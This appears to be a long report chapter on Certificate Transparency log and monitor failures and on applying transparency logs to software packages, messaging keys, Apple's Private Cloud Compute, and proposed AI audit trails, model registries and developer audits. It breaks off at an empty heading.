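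Chrome retired the log. O'Brien (2020), in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, explained that Chrome can't tell an accident from deliberate misbehaviour and so treats nearly every log incident as deliberate. SCTs from before 4 May still counted towards the number a certificate needed. Corey Bonnell, a participant on the mailing list, pointed out that these included about a day of SCTs made after the break-in. O'Brien replied that an earlier date would have broken certificates without protecting anyone, because each certificate also needed an SCT from a log still in service. All the affected certificates had one, so no site stopped working.

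### One wrong bit

In mid-2021 a single bit changed in Yeti 2022, another DigiCert log. A participant on the mailing list traced the fault to one leaf hash and suspected a hardware error, perhaps caused by a cosmic ray. The log had already signed tree heads that depended on the wrong hash.

The earlier eight-entry example shows why this could not be repaired. The correct leaf hash for entry 68 is 76. If a fault changes it to 77 before the log builds the tree, the log computes and signs a top hash of 66 instead of 19. Anyone who rebuilds the tree from the entries gets 19 and sees the mismatch. To make the entries match the signed hash, the operator would have to find an entry whose hash is 77. This is easy with the toy hash, because 7 × 11 is 77, but infeasible with SHA-256. No tree head for Yeti 2022 that covered more than 65,562,066 entries could match the log's contents.

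Ayer argued in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) that losing Yeti 2022 would not affect web users or site operators. The loss would have done much more harm in a system with only one log.

### Twenty-three log failures

In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counts 23 failures from 2016 to 2025 and classes 16 as fatal to the log. In six cases, a log never added certificates it had promised to add. Five logs exceeded their merge delay, five were down for days, and four signed tree heads that contradicted each other. The other three failures were a loss of data, the corrupted entry and the exposed key.

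A dishonest operator would produce contradictory tree heads to hide a certificate, but these had ordinary causes. In 2016 an operator used the same key for a test log and a real one, and in 2020 an operator connected a test log to the real log's data store. Ayer attributes none of the failures to deliberate deception, although the causes of four are uncertain. The list includes only failures that somebody noticed, so it might omit a dishonest operator who deceived a handful of people.

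### Monitors that missed certificates

Anyone may read the logs, but few site owners have the resources to read all of them, so most rely on search services run by others. In *Certificate Transparency in the Wild*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2019) calculated that a monitor following only nine of Google's logs would have had to process about five million new records, or 28 gigabytes, a day in the second half of 2018.

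Li and colleagues tested five of these services. They first obtained 102 certificates for their own domains and searched each service for them. Four services returned every certificate within eight hours of when it was logged. Facebook's service was still missing 21 three to four weeks after they were issued.

The researchers had no complete list of certificates for other people's domains, so they combined the results of all five services and measured each service against the total. For the 1,000 most popular websites, the total was 382,051 certificates, and each service missed between 12.6% and 52.3% of them. For 5,000 less popular sites, each service missed between 0.1% and 22.2%, depending on the service and the group of sites. The true figures could be higher, because a certificate that all five services missed would not appear in the total.

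In *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (2024), Sun, Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison every day for 52 days in early 2020. They added Entrust's search service, chose about 4,000 domains at random from four popularity bands, and collected 964,050 certificates.

| Search service | Missed for the top 1,000 sites, October 2018 | Missed at least once, early 2020 | Never returned, early 2020 |
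|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 12.6% | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| crt.sh | 14.4% | 8.4% | 0% |
| Entrust | not tested | 64.5% | 53.7% |
| Facebook | 34.0% | 65.7% | 39.9% |
| Google | 52.3% | 9.9% | 2.1% |
| SSLMate | 47.1% | 32.2% | 0% |

The misses in the third column include certificates that a service returned a few days late. All of crt.sh's misses were delays. SSLMate showed an error message for most of its misses, so the user knew that the search had failed. A delay still helps an attacker, who can use a false certificate until the domain's owner sees it. Almost all logs added certificates within minutes, so the monitors caused most of the wait. Google's and SSLMate's services needed up to two days to return nearly all new certificates, Censys needed 15, and Entrust took 34 days to return 99% of those it found at all.

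Some gaps came from deliberate limits. SSLMate refused searches for four large domains, including amazonaws.com, to protect the privacy of the companies' customers. Other gaps came from bugs that an attacker could have exploited. Entrust's search was case-sensitive, although browsers ignore case in domain names, so a search for www.facebook.com would have missed a certificate that an attacker obtained for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm".

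Facebook's service lost certificates when it split long results into pages. After Sun and colleagues reported this, Facebook fixed the fault but limited each search to the 10,000 oldest certificates. A search for microsoft.com then returned only expired certificates.

The measurements are more than six years old, and some of the monitors have since changed or closed. Neither study showed that a monitor had missed a false certificate during an attack. But a domain owner who sees nothing suspicious in one monitor's results has weaker evidence than the CT design suggests. Sun and colleagues proposed "watchers", programs that regularly compare the monitors' results and publish any discrepancies, and a single owner could run a small one.

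### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs several CT logs and a monitor that alerts customers to suspicious certificates. Its *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that the company failed to notice twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, one of its own best-known addresses, between February 2024 and August 2025.

Millions of devices send requests to 1.1.1.1 to translate website names into network addresses. An impostor at that address could send people to fake websites. A device that encrypts these requests first checks the server's certificate, which has to contain 1.1.1.1 itself because the device can't look up a name before it has reached the service.

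Fina, a Croatian CA, issued the twelve certificates. It later told Cloudflare that it had been testing its issuing system and had entered the address by mistake. Most of the other names in the certificates were unregistered, such as test11.hr, which suggests that Fina skipped the checks for those as well. Fina revoked nine of the certificates before anyone reported a problem, some within minutes. One of the other three stayed valid for 103 days.

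On 1 September 2025 somebody posted about a certificate on Hacker News, a discussion site. Two people then reported the problem through Cloudflare's channel for reporting security flaws, but its staff misjudged both reports. The company reacted only on 3 September, 34 minutes after a message reached the public CT mailing list. An *Incident Report* on a public list gave serial numbers, links to the logged entries and the rules Fina had apparently broken, so anyone could check the accusation. Microsoft blocked the certificates that evening, and Fina revoked the last of them the next morning.

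Cloudflare identified three failures in its monitoring. The system did not send alerts for certificates that contained IP addresses instead of domain names. It also had too little filtering to separate suspicious certificates from the many genuine ones. Because the alerts were noisy, Cloudflare had left them off for some of its domains.

The logs worked in this case, but partly by luck. Chrome, Android, Apple and Mozilla did not trust Fina by default, although Microsoft did. Most programs that look up website names don't require SCTs, so the certificates could have worked in them without being logged. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, but it could not rule out misuse because it could not have seen an attacker between a user and 1.1.1.1. It also had only Fina's word that the private keys had never left Fina's systems and that Fina had destroyed them.

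### Whether CT identifies the guilty party

The failures so far were accidents or carelessness. In September 2026, Treitz and Künnemann examined what happens when a CA and a log's operator cheat together. They used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols. Given a description of what each party does and which parties an attacker may control, Tamarin searches for a sequence of events that violates a stated property, or proves that none exists. The model assumes that nobody can break the hashes or signatures.

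The property tested was accountability. If a browser accepts a certificate whose contents no CA has properly checked, the evidence must identify every party that caused this and must not implicate anyone innocent. This is a stricter requirement than detecting that something went wrong.

Plain CT passes the test if the logs and the monitor are honest. The monitor finds the false certificate in a log, and the CA's signature on it shows who is responsible. If that CA was authorized by another CA that failed to declare this in a public database, the blame falls on the CA that authorized it.

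Tamarin found an attack that works when the logs are dishonest. The CA issues a false certificate, and the logs sign SCTs for it. The victim's browser checks the SCTs and accepts the certificate. The logs leave the entry out when the monitor reads them, so the monitor never sees the certificate and can't blame anybody.

A log can hide an entry from a monitor by never adding it, or by keeping two versions of its tree and showing the monitor the one without the entry (a split view). Consistency proofs don't expose a split view if each reader compares only the tree heads it has received itself. Each version can still be append-only, so each reader's checks succeed.

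The attack fails if even one of the logs that signed the SCTs is honest, because the monitor will find the certificate there. But the attacker chooses the logs. Chrome and Firefox trust seven log operators, and the attacker needs two of them to collude, so users are safe from this attack only if at least six are honest. Safari trusts eight operators, so at least seven must be honest.

### SCT auditing

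Chrome has a partial remedy called SCT auditing. If a user opts in, Chrome sends Google a random selection of the certificates the user encounters, along with their SCTs. Google then checks whether the logs contain those certificates.

This removes the need to trust the logs. Google receives the certificate from the user, so a log can't hide it. If the certificate is false, the CA's signature on it identifies the CA. If the entry is still missing from the log after the merge delay, the SCT identifies the log. Treitz and Künnemann proved that both ways of identifying the culprit work even if every CA and log is dishonest, as long as the monitor is honest.

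The guarantee covers only the certificates that browsers actually send. Suppose each participating browser reports a certificate with probability p, and attackers present a false certificate to such browsers n times. One use escapes with probability 1 − p. If the choices are independent, all n escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one report is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01 and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. (The 1% is an example, not Chrome's actual rate.) With ten uses it is under 10%, and with 300 it is about 95%. Auditing is therefore good at catching mass attacks like the one in Iran in 2011, which involved nearly 300,000 network addresses. An attacker who targets one dissident or bank employee runs little risk of being caught this way, and none if the victim has not opted in or uses Firefox or Safari, which have no such auditing.

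Auditing also reduces users' privacy, because the certificates reveal some of the sites a user has visited. It gives Google more power over CT too, because Google runs the only monitor that receives these reports.

### Gossip

An older proposal, called gossip, would have revealed less to the monitor. Users' browsers would have passed on the signed tree heads they received from logs instead of the certificates. The IETF published drafts until 2018, but browsers never adopted the idea.

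In the eight-entry example, suppose a log's operator shows one reader a tree with entry 68 and another reader a tree with 86 in its place. The first reader receives a signed tree head with the top hash 19, and the second receives one with the top hash 41, both for a log of eight entries. Once the readers compare the two tree heads, they have proof that the operator showed them conflicting trees, and anyone can check it. If the trees have different sizes, the readers ask the operator for a consistency proof, which the operator can't produce.

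However, this evidence is not enough to identify a dishonest CA. Treitz and Künnemann found that a log's operator can show the browser a tree containing the certificate and then withhold that version from the monitor. The monitor can detect that the operator cheated, but without the missing certificate, it can't determine whether the certificate was false or which CA issued it. The operator could also have hidden a legitimate certificate to cause a false alarm.

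| System | Parties that must be honest for the guilty CA to be identified | Can the monitor identify a log that hides entries? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CT | Monitor and logs | No |
| CT with gossip | Monitor and logs | Yes |
| CT with SCT auditing | Monitor | Yes, for audited certificates |

### The monitor who knows the truth

Each of these results assumes a monitor that knows which certificates are genuine. A company can usually be that monitor for its own domains, though even Cloudflare failed at this in the Fina case. The assumption is less realistic for Google, which receives certificates for everybody's domains, and less realistic still for records of AI evaluations, where no outsider knows what the log should contain.

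A monitor could also receive a false certificate and not disclose it. Nobody could then show whether it had ignored the certificate or never received it. Treitz and Künnemann tried adding signed receipts to their model, so that the monitor gives the browser a receipt for each report. If the domain owner later finds the false certificate in use, the receipt shows that the monitor had received it. This evidence identifies the guilty parties even if the CA, the logs and the monitor are all dishonest, but somebody still has to find the certificate and recognise it as false. The receipts are only a sketch, and no browser maker has adopted them.

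### Cheaper logs

Logs have become expensive to run. In 2025, Cloudflare described databases of 5 to 10 terabytes that answer tens of millions of requests a day, and only six organisations operated logs at the time. In *DigiCert working to address log issues* (2025), DigiCert reported that one log had reached 1.25 billion entries, although it had tested its software only up to 1 billion. DigiCert recommended shutting the log down before it failed.

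In May 2024 Let's Encrypt introduced Sunlight, software for a simpler kind of log. It stores entries and hashes in numbered files called tiles, which never change once they are full. An ordinary file server can deliver the tiles, and caches can keep copies close to readers. A monitor downloads the tiles and computes any proof it needs, so the log doesn't have to run a large database to handle individual queries. Chrome began taking applications from such logs in April 2025.

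The new logs also return an SCT only after they have added the certificate to the tree, which usually takes one or two seconds in Cloudflare's version, so they can't build up a backlog of certificates they have promised to add. The SCT contains the entry's position, so an auditor can go straight to the right tile. Ayer, who recommends this design, estimates that the design and better protection against configuration mistakes would together have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures.

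Cheaper logs help monitors less, because monitors still have to read every entry. The number of entries is also growing. The maximum lifetime of a certificate was 398 days in 2025 and is due to fall to 47 days by March 2029, so a site that once needed about one certificate a year will need about eight. Let's Encrypt also offers certificates that last only six days.

### Merkle Tree Certificates

Even with the new logs, the browser has no proof that a certificate's entry is in the tree. Merkle Tree Certificates, a design by engineers at Google, Cloudflare and elsewhere, would provide that proof by making logging part of issuing a certificate.

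Under this design the CA keeps a log of everything it issues. To issue a certificate, it adds an entry with the site's name and key, and signs the new state of the tree instead of signing each certificate separately. Other organisations check that the log has only grown and add their own signatures. The site then receives a certificate with an inclusion proof. A CA can't leave such a certificate out of its log, because browsers reject certificates that lack this proof, and the proof requires a log entry.

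The designers mainly want to keep certificates small, because signatures that can withstand quantum computers are much larger than today's and a certificate with SCTs needs several. A browser that has received recent tree heads through its updates could check a new certificate with only a short list of hashes. Google and Cloudflare announced a trial in 2025.

A browser would still need to know that it was seeing the same tree as everyone else, so the design relies on the additional signers to refuse to sign a second version. It also relies on monitors to read the logs. The Fina certificates were in public logs for up to eighteen months before Cloudflare learned of them, and a proof of inclusion would not have alerted it any sooner.

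## 2015 to 2026: the same kind of log for software, keys and AI services

A Merkle tree can hold any list, so from 2015 engineers adapted the design of Certificate Transparency (CT) to other records, including software packages, the keys of messaging apps and the programs on AI servers. The hashing stayed much the same, but the new systems differ in who can recognise a bad entry and in whether anything stops working when an entry is missing.

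transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs*, an article for engineers who build such systems, warns that "Lies can also be recorded in logs", so somebody who understands the entries has to examine them.

### Software packages

Programs in Go, a programming language from Google, usually include modules, which are packages of code that other people have published. Each project has a file called go.sum with the hashes of the module versions it uses. If a later download of the same version has different contents, its hash does not match the one in the file. This check did not help the first time a developer downloaded a version, because the file had no hash for it yet.

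*Proposal* (Cox and Valsorda, 2019) suggested filling the gap with a public checksum database, in effect one go.sum file for all public modules. According to Go's page for the service, the command that downloads modules has checked them against this database by default since Go 1.13. Developers can turn the check off, and companies can exempt private modules so that the module names don't reach a public server.

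If an attacker takes over a module author's account and replaces the code of version 1.4.0, the go command rejects the altered copy because the database still holds the original hash. According to The Go Blog, even the author can't change a published version undetected. To fix a mistake, the author has to release a new version, which gets its own entry.

A breach in this system is a single version with two different hashes. Anyone can use a program to search the whole log for breaches, without understanding the software's code. But if version 1.4.0 was malicious from the start, the database records its hash as usual and every developer receives the same malicious code.

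### Keys for private messages

In an end-to-end encrypted messaging service, the sender's phone encrypts each message with the recipient's public key, so the company running the service can't read it. But the phone usually gets that key from the company's directory. According to a draft IETF standard, a dishonest or hacked provider could substitute a different key and then eavesdrop on the user or impersonate them.

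CONIKS, an early defence from 2015, extends CT's tree structure to keys, as Zhang notes in *Right to History* (2026). The provider commits to its whole directory with a tree of hashes and regularly publishes the signed top hash. Each user's app looks up that user's entry and raises an alarm if it finds an unfamiliar key. The app knows its own keys, so it can do this without the user's help.

The operator of a CT log can't prove that a search for one name returned every match. Another version of the IETF draft combines the log with a prefix tree, in which a user's name determines where the entry goes. Because there is only one place to look, the provider can prove which key it lists for a name, or that it lists none. Once somebody had decided which evaluations to require, an AI safety log could similarly give each one a fixed place, so that readers could see which places were empty.

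*The Architecture of Accountability* (2026), a set of slides from Open Source Summit North America, points to key transparency in Apple's iMessage and at Proton, an encrypted email provider. In iMessage the feature is optional, and it warns users about a suspicious key instead of blocking the conversation.

### Signatures on software and AI models

Sigstore is a free service for signing software. Developers prove who they are with an existing account, such as an email address, and Sigstore records the identity, a certificate and the signature in a public log called Rekor. An attacker who takes over the account can produce a valid signature on malicious software, but the signature appears in the log, where only the account's owner can tell that it was unauthorized.

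Sigstore does not stop anyone from installing unsigned software, but other systems can add that rule. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) describes a way to process data from people's devices on protected servers. In this system, a device can require proof of an entry in Rekor before it accepts the server's software and data policy. Outsiders who read the log can then list every program the device might accept.

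Publishers can sign the files that make up an AI model in the same way, and Sigstore's developers maintain a tool for this. A company that downloads a signed model can check who published it and whether the files have changed since they were signed. It can't tell from the signature whether the publisher tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

SCITT, a more general design, logs signed statements about products, which could include a statement that a program had passed a security test. This makes it close in form to an AI safety log. Under IETF's *SCITT Architecture* (2023), the issuer signs each statement and can prove to anyone that it was registered in an append-only log. An earlier draft, IETF's *SCITT Architecture* (2022), requires each logging service to keep its own registry consistent but assumes no consistency between services. A reader looking for a developer's unfavourable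 test results would therefore need to know every service the developer used.

### A phone that refuses unlogged servers

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is an AI service that can access users' data only if its software is in a public log. Apple announced it in June 2024 and released it that October. iPhones and Macs handle simple AI tasks themselves and send harder ones, such as summarising an email, to larger models on PCC servers. Those servers have to decrypt a request to answer it, so encryption alone can't keep the contents from whoever controls the servers.

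Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how a device decides whether to send its data:

1. Apple records the hashes of each software release in an append-only log.
2. A server starts up and runs only code that Apple has signed. A security chip holds the server's private key and prevents anyone from copying it.
3. The user's device asks for available servers. For each one it gets a public key and an attestation, which is a signed statement from the server's hardware identifying the software it is running.
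4. The device checks the certificate that the server received when Apple installed it, and compares the hashes in the attestation with the releases in the log.
5. If both checks succeed, the device encrypts the request so that only the approved servers can open it. A server that fails gets no usable key.
6. The server decrypts the request, sends back an answer and deletes the data.

The public key has to belong to the software in the attestation. Mortensen (2025) explains in *The Unofficial Guide to Apple’s Private Cloud Compute* that a server could otherwise present a reassuring attestation and then have the device encrypt the request for someone else.

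In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) took apart the software on Apple's devices, confirmed that it uses the PCC protocol, and found the program that checks the attestations, privatecloudcomputed. The device does not check every server itself. PCC servers also check one another on its behalf, according to the contents list of Apple's security guide, as captured by ConductAtlas.

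If an intruder changes a release so that it saves every request, its hash changes too. Even if the altered program passes the server's own startup checks, the device finds no matching entry in the log and doesn't send the data. But if Apple signs the altered program and logs it as a new release, the device accepts it, and people can discover the change only by examining that release.

### What outsiders can examine

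Apple promises to publish the software for each release within 90 days of logging it or when the relevant updates become available, whichever is sooner. A device may therefore send data to a release before anyone outside Apple can study the software.

Ordinary users can't recognise a harmful release, so Apple pays researchers who find problems. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* offers up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code and up to $1 million for a remote attack that lets the attacker run any code with any permissions. Apple also gives them tools to check the log's consistency, download each release and run it in a simulated server on a Mac.

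They do not get all the source code, and they can't rebuild the published programs from source to check that they match. Anyone can do this with the logged firmware of USB Armory, a tiny computer. Dittmar and colleagues also found that Apple's servers skipped a signature check on one kind of access token, although the published source code includes it. Tokens meant for a single use worked between two and five times. Neither fault let an unlogged server receive data, but both show that reading the source doesn't fully reveal how the running service behaves.

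The check also depends on trustworthy hardware. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, 2025) notes that the makers of commercial protected hardware explicitly exclude attackers with physical access from the threats they defend against. To guard against such attackers, Apple photographs the components before sealing each server, and an outside observer monitors the checks at the data centre. Requests also carry no user identity, so somebody who compromised one server could not easily steer a chosen person's data to it. Users still have to trust Apple to run the supply chain and issue the servers' certificates properly.

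In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, which use processors from Nvidia and Intel. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an additional append-only ledger of the hardware there. For components that could leak user data, security chips or keys from at least two independent vendors must support the attestation. Apple still approves all the software. InfoQ (2026) reported that Apple was introducing the protections gradually during a summer preview, while its own servers kept running in parallel.

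### Logged programs that keep the data

Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, tested what a device could miss if it only checked for a log entry. Their subject was an Apple service that sends original photographs to PCC to be certified as genuine. They couldn't run their own programs on Apple's servers, so they built a small imitation with a simulated attestation and a signed Merkle tree.

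The researchers put two photo-processing programs in the log and gave each the same 27 photographs. Both programs passed every check and returned byte-for-byte identical images. But one also saved about 48 kilobytes of the kind of data a model computes when it learns from an example. The researchers could use this data to reconstruct a 64-by-64-pixel version of the photograph almost perfectly.

The result follows from the setup, because the researchers had approved both programs themselves and nobody inspected either. It is not evidence that Apple keeps photographs. In the real PCC, a researcher might find such code in the published release, and the servers discard their storage keys at every restart. Still, the experiment shows that the device can verify which program is running, but not whether that program does what Apple promises.

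An outsider who verified every hash in the log would learn even less about the AI model's answers. Apple's research tools come with demonstration models, and Apple offers no general way to send custom questions to the real one. Dittmar and colleagues had to switch off a security feature on a Mac to do so. The real model scored somewhat below Apple's published result on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its answers to moral dilemmas differed from those of other companies' models.

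### Google, Meta and Microsoft

*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) ranks services of this kind by whether the company itself, third parties or the wider community reviews them. Google's equivalent of PCC started with third-party review. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says Google publishes the hashes of its server programs in a ledger before the programs handle any traffic. Google's own systems check the servers against internal reference values and give a secret key to those that pass. Users' devices communicate only with servers that hold this key.

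Outsiders could not yet inspect the evidence connecting a running server to the ledger, though Google planned to allow this in a later release. Until then, they had to rely on audits. The security company NCC Group (2025) spent 44 person-days auditing a group of components that included the log.

In April 2025, Meta announced Private Processing for AI features in WhatsApp. In a passage quoted by sysdesign-wiki, Meta says the app checks a server's software against a third-party ledger and connects only if the software passes. This would give Meta less control over the record than Apple has over its own record. Mortensen, whose company sells a similar service, also mentions a private preview from Microsoft.

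| System | Who can recognise a bad entry | What counts as a breach | What the software refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT | The domain's owner | A certificate the owner never authorised | Browsers reject unlogged certificates |
| Go checksum database | Anyone, with a program | Two hashes for one version | The go command rejects a module with the wrong hash |
| Key transparency in iMessage | The user's own device | A key the user did not add | Nothing, but the user gets a warning |
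| Sigstore | The owner of the signing account | A signature the owner did not make | Nothing, unless the installer requires a signature |
| Private Cloud Compute | Researchers who study the release | Software that breaks Apple's privacy promises | Devices withhold data from unlogged servers |
| Private AI Compute | Mainly auditors, at first | Software that breaks Google's privacy promises | Devices avoid servers without Google's key |

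With CT, browser makers could punish a certificate authority because it needed their browsers to accept its certificates. Apple makes the phones, approves the server software and decides what goes in the log. The phones check that the server software has been logged, which guards against intruders, rogue employees and secret changes to the software, but the check imposes no penalty on Apple for logging a bad release. A frontier developer could build the same check into its own app, so that the app refused any model without a logged approval. However, the developer would still grant the approvals, and it could remove the check in the next update.

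## 2020 to 2026: proposals for AI audit trails and model registries

From 2020 onwards, researchers also proposed recording how AI developers train a model, which tests they run before release and who approves it. Most of these proposals share CT's aim of making mistakes and misconduct visible, but not its design. They rely on a government database, auditors who can read confidential files, or a log inside the company. The few that copy CT's Merkle tree mostly record how a model was built or what AI agents (models that carry out tasks through software tools) did.

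### A flight recorder for AI

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report whose lead author was Miles Brundage, called for AI audit trails, which it defined as traceable logs of the steps in a system's operation, and possibly also in its design and testing. A trail could run from the decision about what a system is for, through training, to the investigation of an accident.

The report pointed to flight data recorders, which store several kinds of data about an aircraft every second. Many industries, including nuclear power, follow the safety standard IEC 61508, and such standards often specify which records to keep. AI had no equivalent, although developers could already save code changes, logs of training runs and everything a model produced. The report therefore recommended that standards bodies work with academics and companies on requirements for safety-critical uses of AI,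 and publish them free of charge.

Auditors and regulators were expected to use these records. The paper lists protection against tampering as something to weigh against efficiency and completeness, but describes no way to provide it and no penalty for a company that keeps no audit trail.

### A national register of models

Governments already keep registers of medicines, chemicals and nuclear material. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed that they also keep one for the most capable AI models. A developer would have to register a model before releasing it to the public. The entry would describe the developer, the model's size, architecture and functions, the data, hardware and computing power used to develop it, the security measures, and how the developer monitors the model after release. It would also include the methods and results of any evaluations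 the developer had run.

Developers would report the tests they had chosen to run, with the result for each test item where possible, and any successful attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. The registry would not require any particular test, because McKernon and colleagues thought no existing test could show that a model was safe. The proposed fields do not include who approved the release or why.

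Developers would review their entries twice a year and confirm or update them. AI products change faster than that. OpenAI, for example, updated the system card for GPT-6 Astra six times in its first month. To reduce paperwork, developers could also group models into families and keep information current for only the most capable models. A weaker model with poorer safeguards might then go unnoticed.

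Only approved officials would be able to read the entries, though the public could look up whether a model was registered. Publishing test results could help attackers misuse a model, and publishing technical details could help rivals. McKernon and colleagues add that a private registry would be quicker to set up and would meet less resistance from developers.

The design has no technical protection against false entries. It relies on fines, set as a share of the company's annual turnover, and on a rule that businesses may use only registered models. Registered models could carry a stamp, which the proposal compares to a website's certificate and the browser padlock. The public would see the stamp but not the issuer's full records, as with certificates before CT.

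China had a model registry by 2024, and cities such as Amsterdam and Helsinki listed the algorithms their governments used. McKernon and colleagues considered the existing requirements too limited to give governments the oversight they have in other industries.

### Approvals in the same log as test results

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues for one chronological log that covers training, evaluation, release and later incidents. It uses a case like that of a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank needs to know which version of the model was running that day and who had approved it, but that information is scattered across emails, configuration files and test records.

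The log would hold three kinds of human decision alongside the technical entries. An approval allows a step such as a release. A waiver permits a departure from a normal control for a limited time or purpose. An attestation is a formal statement, for instance that the evaluations are complete. Each entry records the person responsible, the reason, any conditions, the model version, and where to find supporting documents. These entries are the closest any of the proposals comes to the contents of an AI safety log. For high-risk uses, the rules could require a logged approval before each release, and a program could check for it.

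A hash chain protects the entries. Each new hash covers both the new entry and the hash before it:

new hash = SHA-256(entry || previous hash)

A toy hash chain multiplies each entry by 7, adds 3 times the previous hash, adds 1, and keeps the last two digits as the new hash. With a starting hash of 0, the entries 12, 25 and 31 give the hashes 85, 31 and 11. If somebody changes 25 to 26, the last two hashes become 38 and 32.

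A company that controls the whole hash-chained log can alter an entry and recalculate every hash after it, and the chain will still pass the check. It can also delete the most recent entries, because the remaining ones still form a valid chain. To detect either change, someone outside the company, such as an auditor, needs a copy of a recent hash. Ojewale and colleagues suggest registering hashes with an outside service or having a neutral party run the log, but treat both as optional.

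A hash chain also takes longer to check than a Merkle tree. With a million entries, linking an early entry to the latest hash takes almost a million steps in a chain and about 20 in a tree.

Ojewale and colleagues published a working version of their audit trail as a small Python library. It attaches to common training software and records runs automatically, while managers enter approvals, waivers and attestations by typing commands. The library shows that the log is feasible, but it can't make managers record their decisions, or do so honestly. The proposal includes no penalty and leaves open who would control access. A company could keep its log private and publish signed references to particular entries, with only harmless details such as a version number and a hash.

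### The reasons behind a certificate

CT does not record the reasons for an approval, so the logs could not settle the Symantec dispute. *Towards Greater Accountability*, a blog post by the security engineer Ryan Hurst, proposes that CAs also publish a log of the basis for each decision to issue a certificate.

An entry would record when the request arrived, which account key the applicant used, how the CA checked that the applicant controlled the domain, and whether checks from several points on the internet agreed. It would also preserve the domain's CAA record at the time, in case the owner later changed it. Each certificate's details would form a small Merkle tree, and a larger tree would cover all the small ones. CAs could sign the records in batches and keep them in cheap storage.

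A domain owner who found an unfamiliar certificate could then look up why the CA had issued it. The CA would still write the entries, so it could record a check it never made. The owner might catch this, because a real check often leaves a trace on the owner's server. An outside tester could similarly check an AI developer's log against the tester's own dated records.

In a comment under the post, Tim Hollebeek recalled making almost the same proposal three or four years earlier and said it failed because a Google employee opposed it. Hurst returned to the subject in 2026 with *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have*, which describes a CA whose software produces evidence of the exact policy behind each decision. This requires a policy precise enough to run as a program, and safety frameworks that say a developer "may consider" a measure are far less precise than that.

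### Auditors with access to the files

By January 2026, Brundage and colleagues had concluded that public transparency alone could not justify trust in frontier developers. Many important details are confidential for good reasons, and interpreting them takes expertise. They proposed giving independent auditors access to a developer's systems, documents and staff. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the auditors' full report. The public could get a summary, with the auditors' statement that the summary was fair.

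The proposal has four levels of assurance, with very rough cost estimates:

- **Level 1:** Auditors spend a few weeks to a few months on one system and largely take the company's word about everything else. This might cost $300,000 to $600,000.
- **Level 2:** Over several months, auditors read records of release decisions, interview staff and repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations. This might cost $1 million or more.
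- **Level 3:** Auditors work with the company for years and may examine any system, process or decision.
- **Level 4:** Several teams monitor the company continuously for deliberate deception, using tamper-evident logs across its infrastructure and unannounced inspections. Either of the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first level 1 audits. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible when they wrote.

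A level 2 audit could reveal that a developer had published only its most favourable results. But the developer could have edited the approval records before the auditors saw them, because the plan does not require tamper-evident logging until level 4. Developers could probably introduce such logging sooner for release approvals, since a log of those alone would be tiny compared with logs covering a company's entire infrastructure.

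Auditors can also miss records that a company withholds. Brundage and colleagues suggest paying whistleblowers and tracking how the company uses its computing power. For example, if declared work accounts for 97% of the available computing time, any hidden training run must fit in the other 3%. Tracking would work less well for hidden evaluations, which usually need far less computing power than training.

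If a developer refused access without a good reason, the auditors would draw unfavourable conclusions. Governments could also make audits a condition of buying AI services. A new oversight body, modelled on the one for auditors of American public companies, could withdraw the credentials of auditors who did poor work.

Auditors sometimes fail. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron, the energy company, as a warning about auditors who depend on a few large clients for their income. On the web, Symantec's own audit missed test certificates that Google then found in the public logs within minutes. Such failures are a reason to have a public log even where auditors have confidential access.

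### A published identity for each model

In August 2026 Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposed a way for outsiders to check a developer's evaluations. At present they can't confirm that the tested model is the one they are using or that the published transcript is complete. A model can also change from one day to the next while keeping the same name. Tang proposed three steps:

1. The developer includes a hash of each released version in the model's name. The model has to be able to run in a way that always gives the same output for the same input, so that others can repeat a test.
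2. The evaluations for the system card take place on protected hardware. It records the complete transcripts and the hashes of the inputs, and attests to what was run.
3. The developer places an identical copy of the model in escrow, with the conditions for its release fixed in advance. For instance, it could become public once other public models had overtaken it on every risk being tracked. Anyone could then check the model against the hash and the transcript.

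Before the model becomes public, the developer could show that particular answers came from the model with the published hash. It would do this with zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement without revealing the data behind it.

The steps would make it harder for a developer to test one model and release another, or to delete an embarrassing answer from a transcript. But they would not expose a test that the developer ran elsewhere and kept private. They also do not cover the decision to release the model, and Tang suggests no penalty for developers that ignore them.

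The hash would have to cover more than the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Brundage and colleagues note that changing a filter, a tool or the standing instructions can alter how a system behaves even if the model stays the same. Similarly, Tang noted that publishing only the weights of a social media recommendation engine would not show which system the company had released. Even a complete hash only identifies a system, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a model's identity does not show that it is trustworthy.

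Some of the necessary technology exists. According to Brundage and colleagues, the privacy software developer OpenMined has tested evaluations on protected hardware with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only with small systems that were not in public use. Zero-knowledge proofs still needed too much computing power to be practical at scale.

### How a registry, an audit and a public log differ

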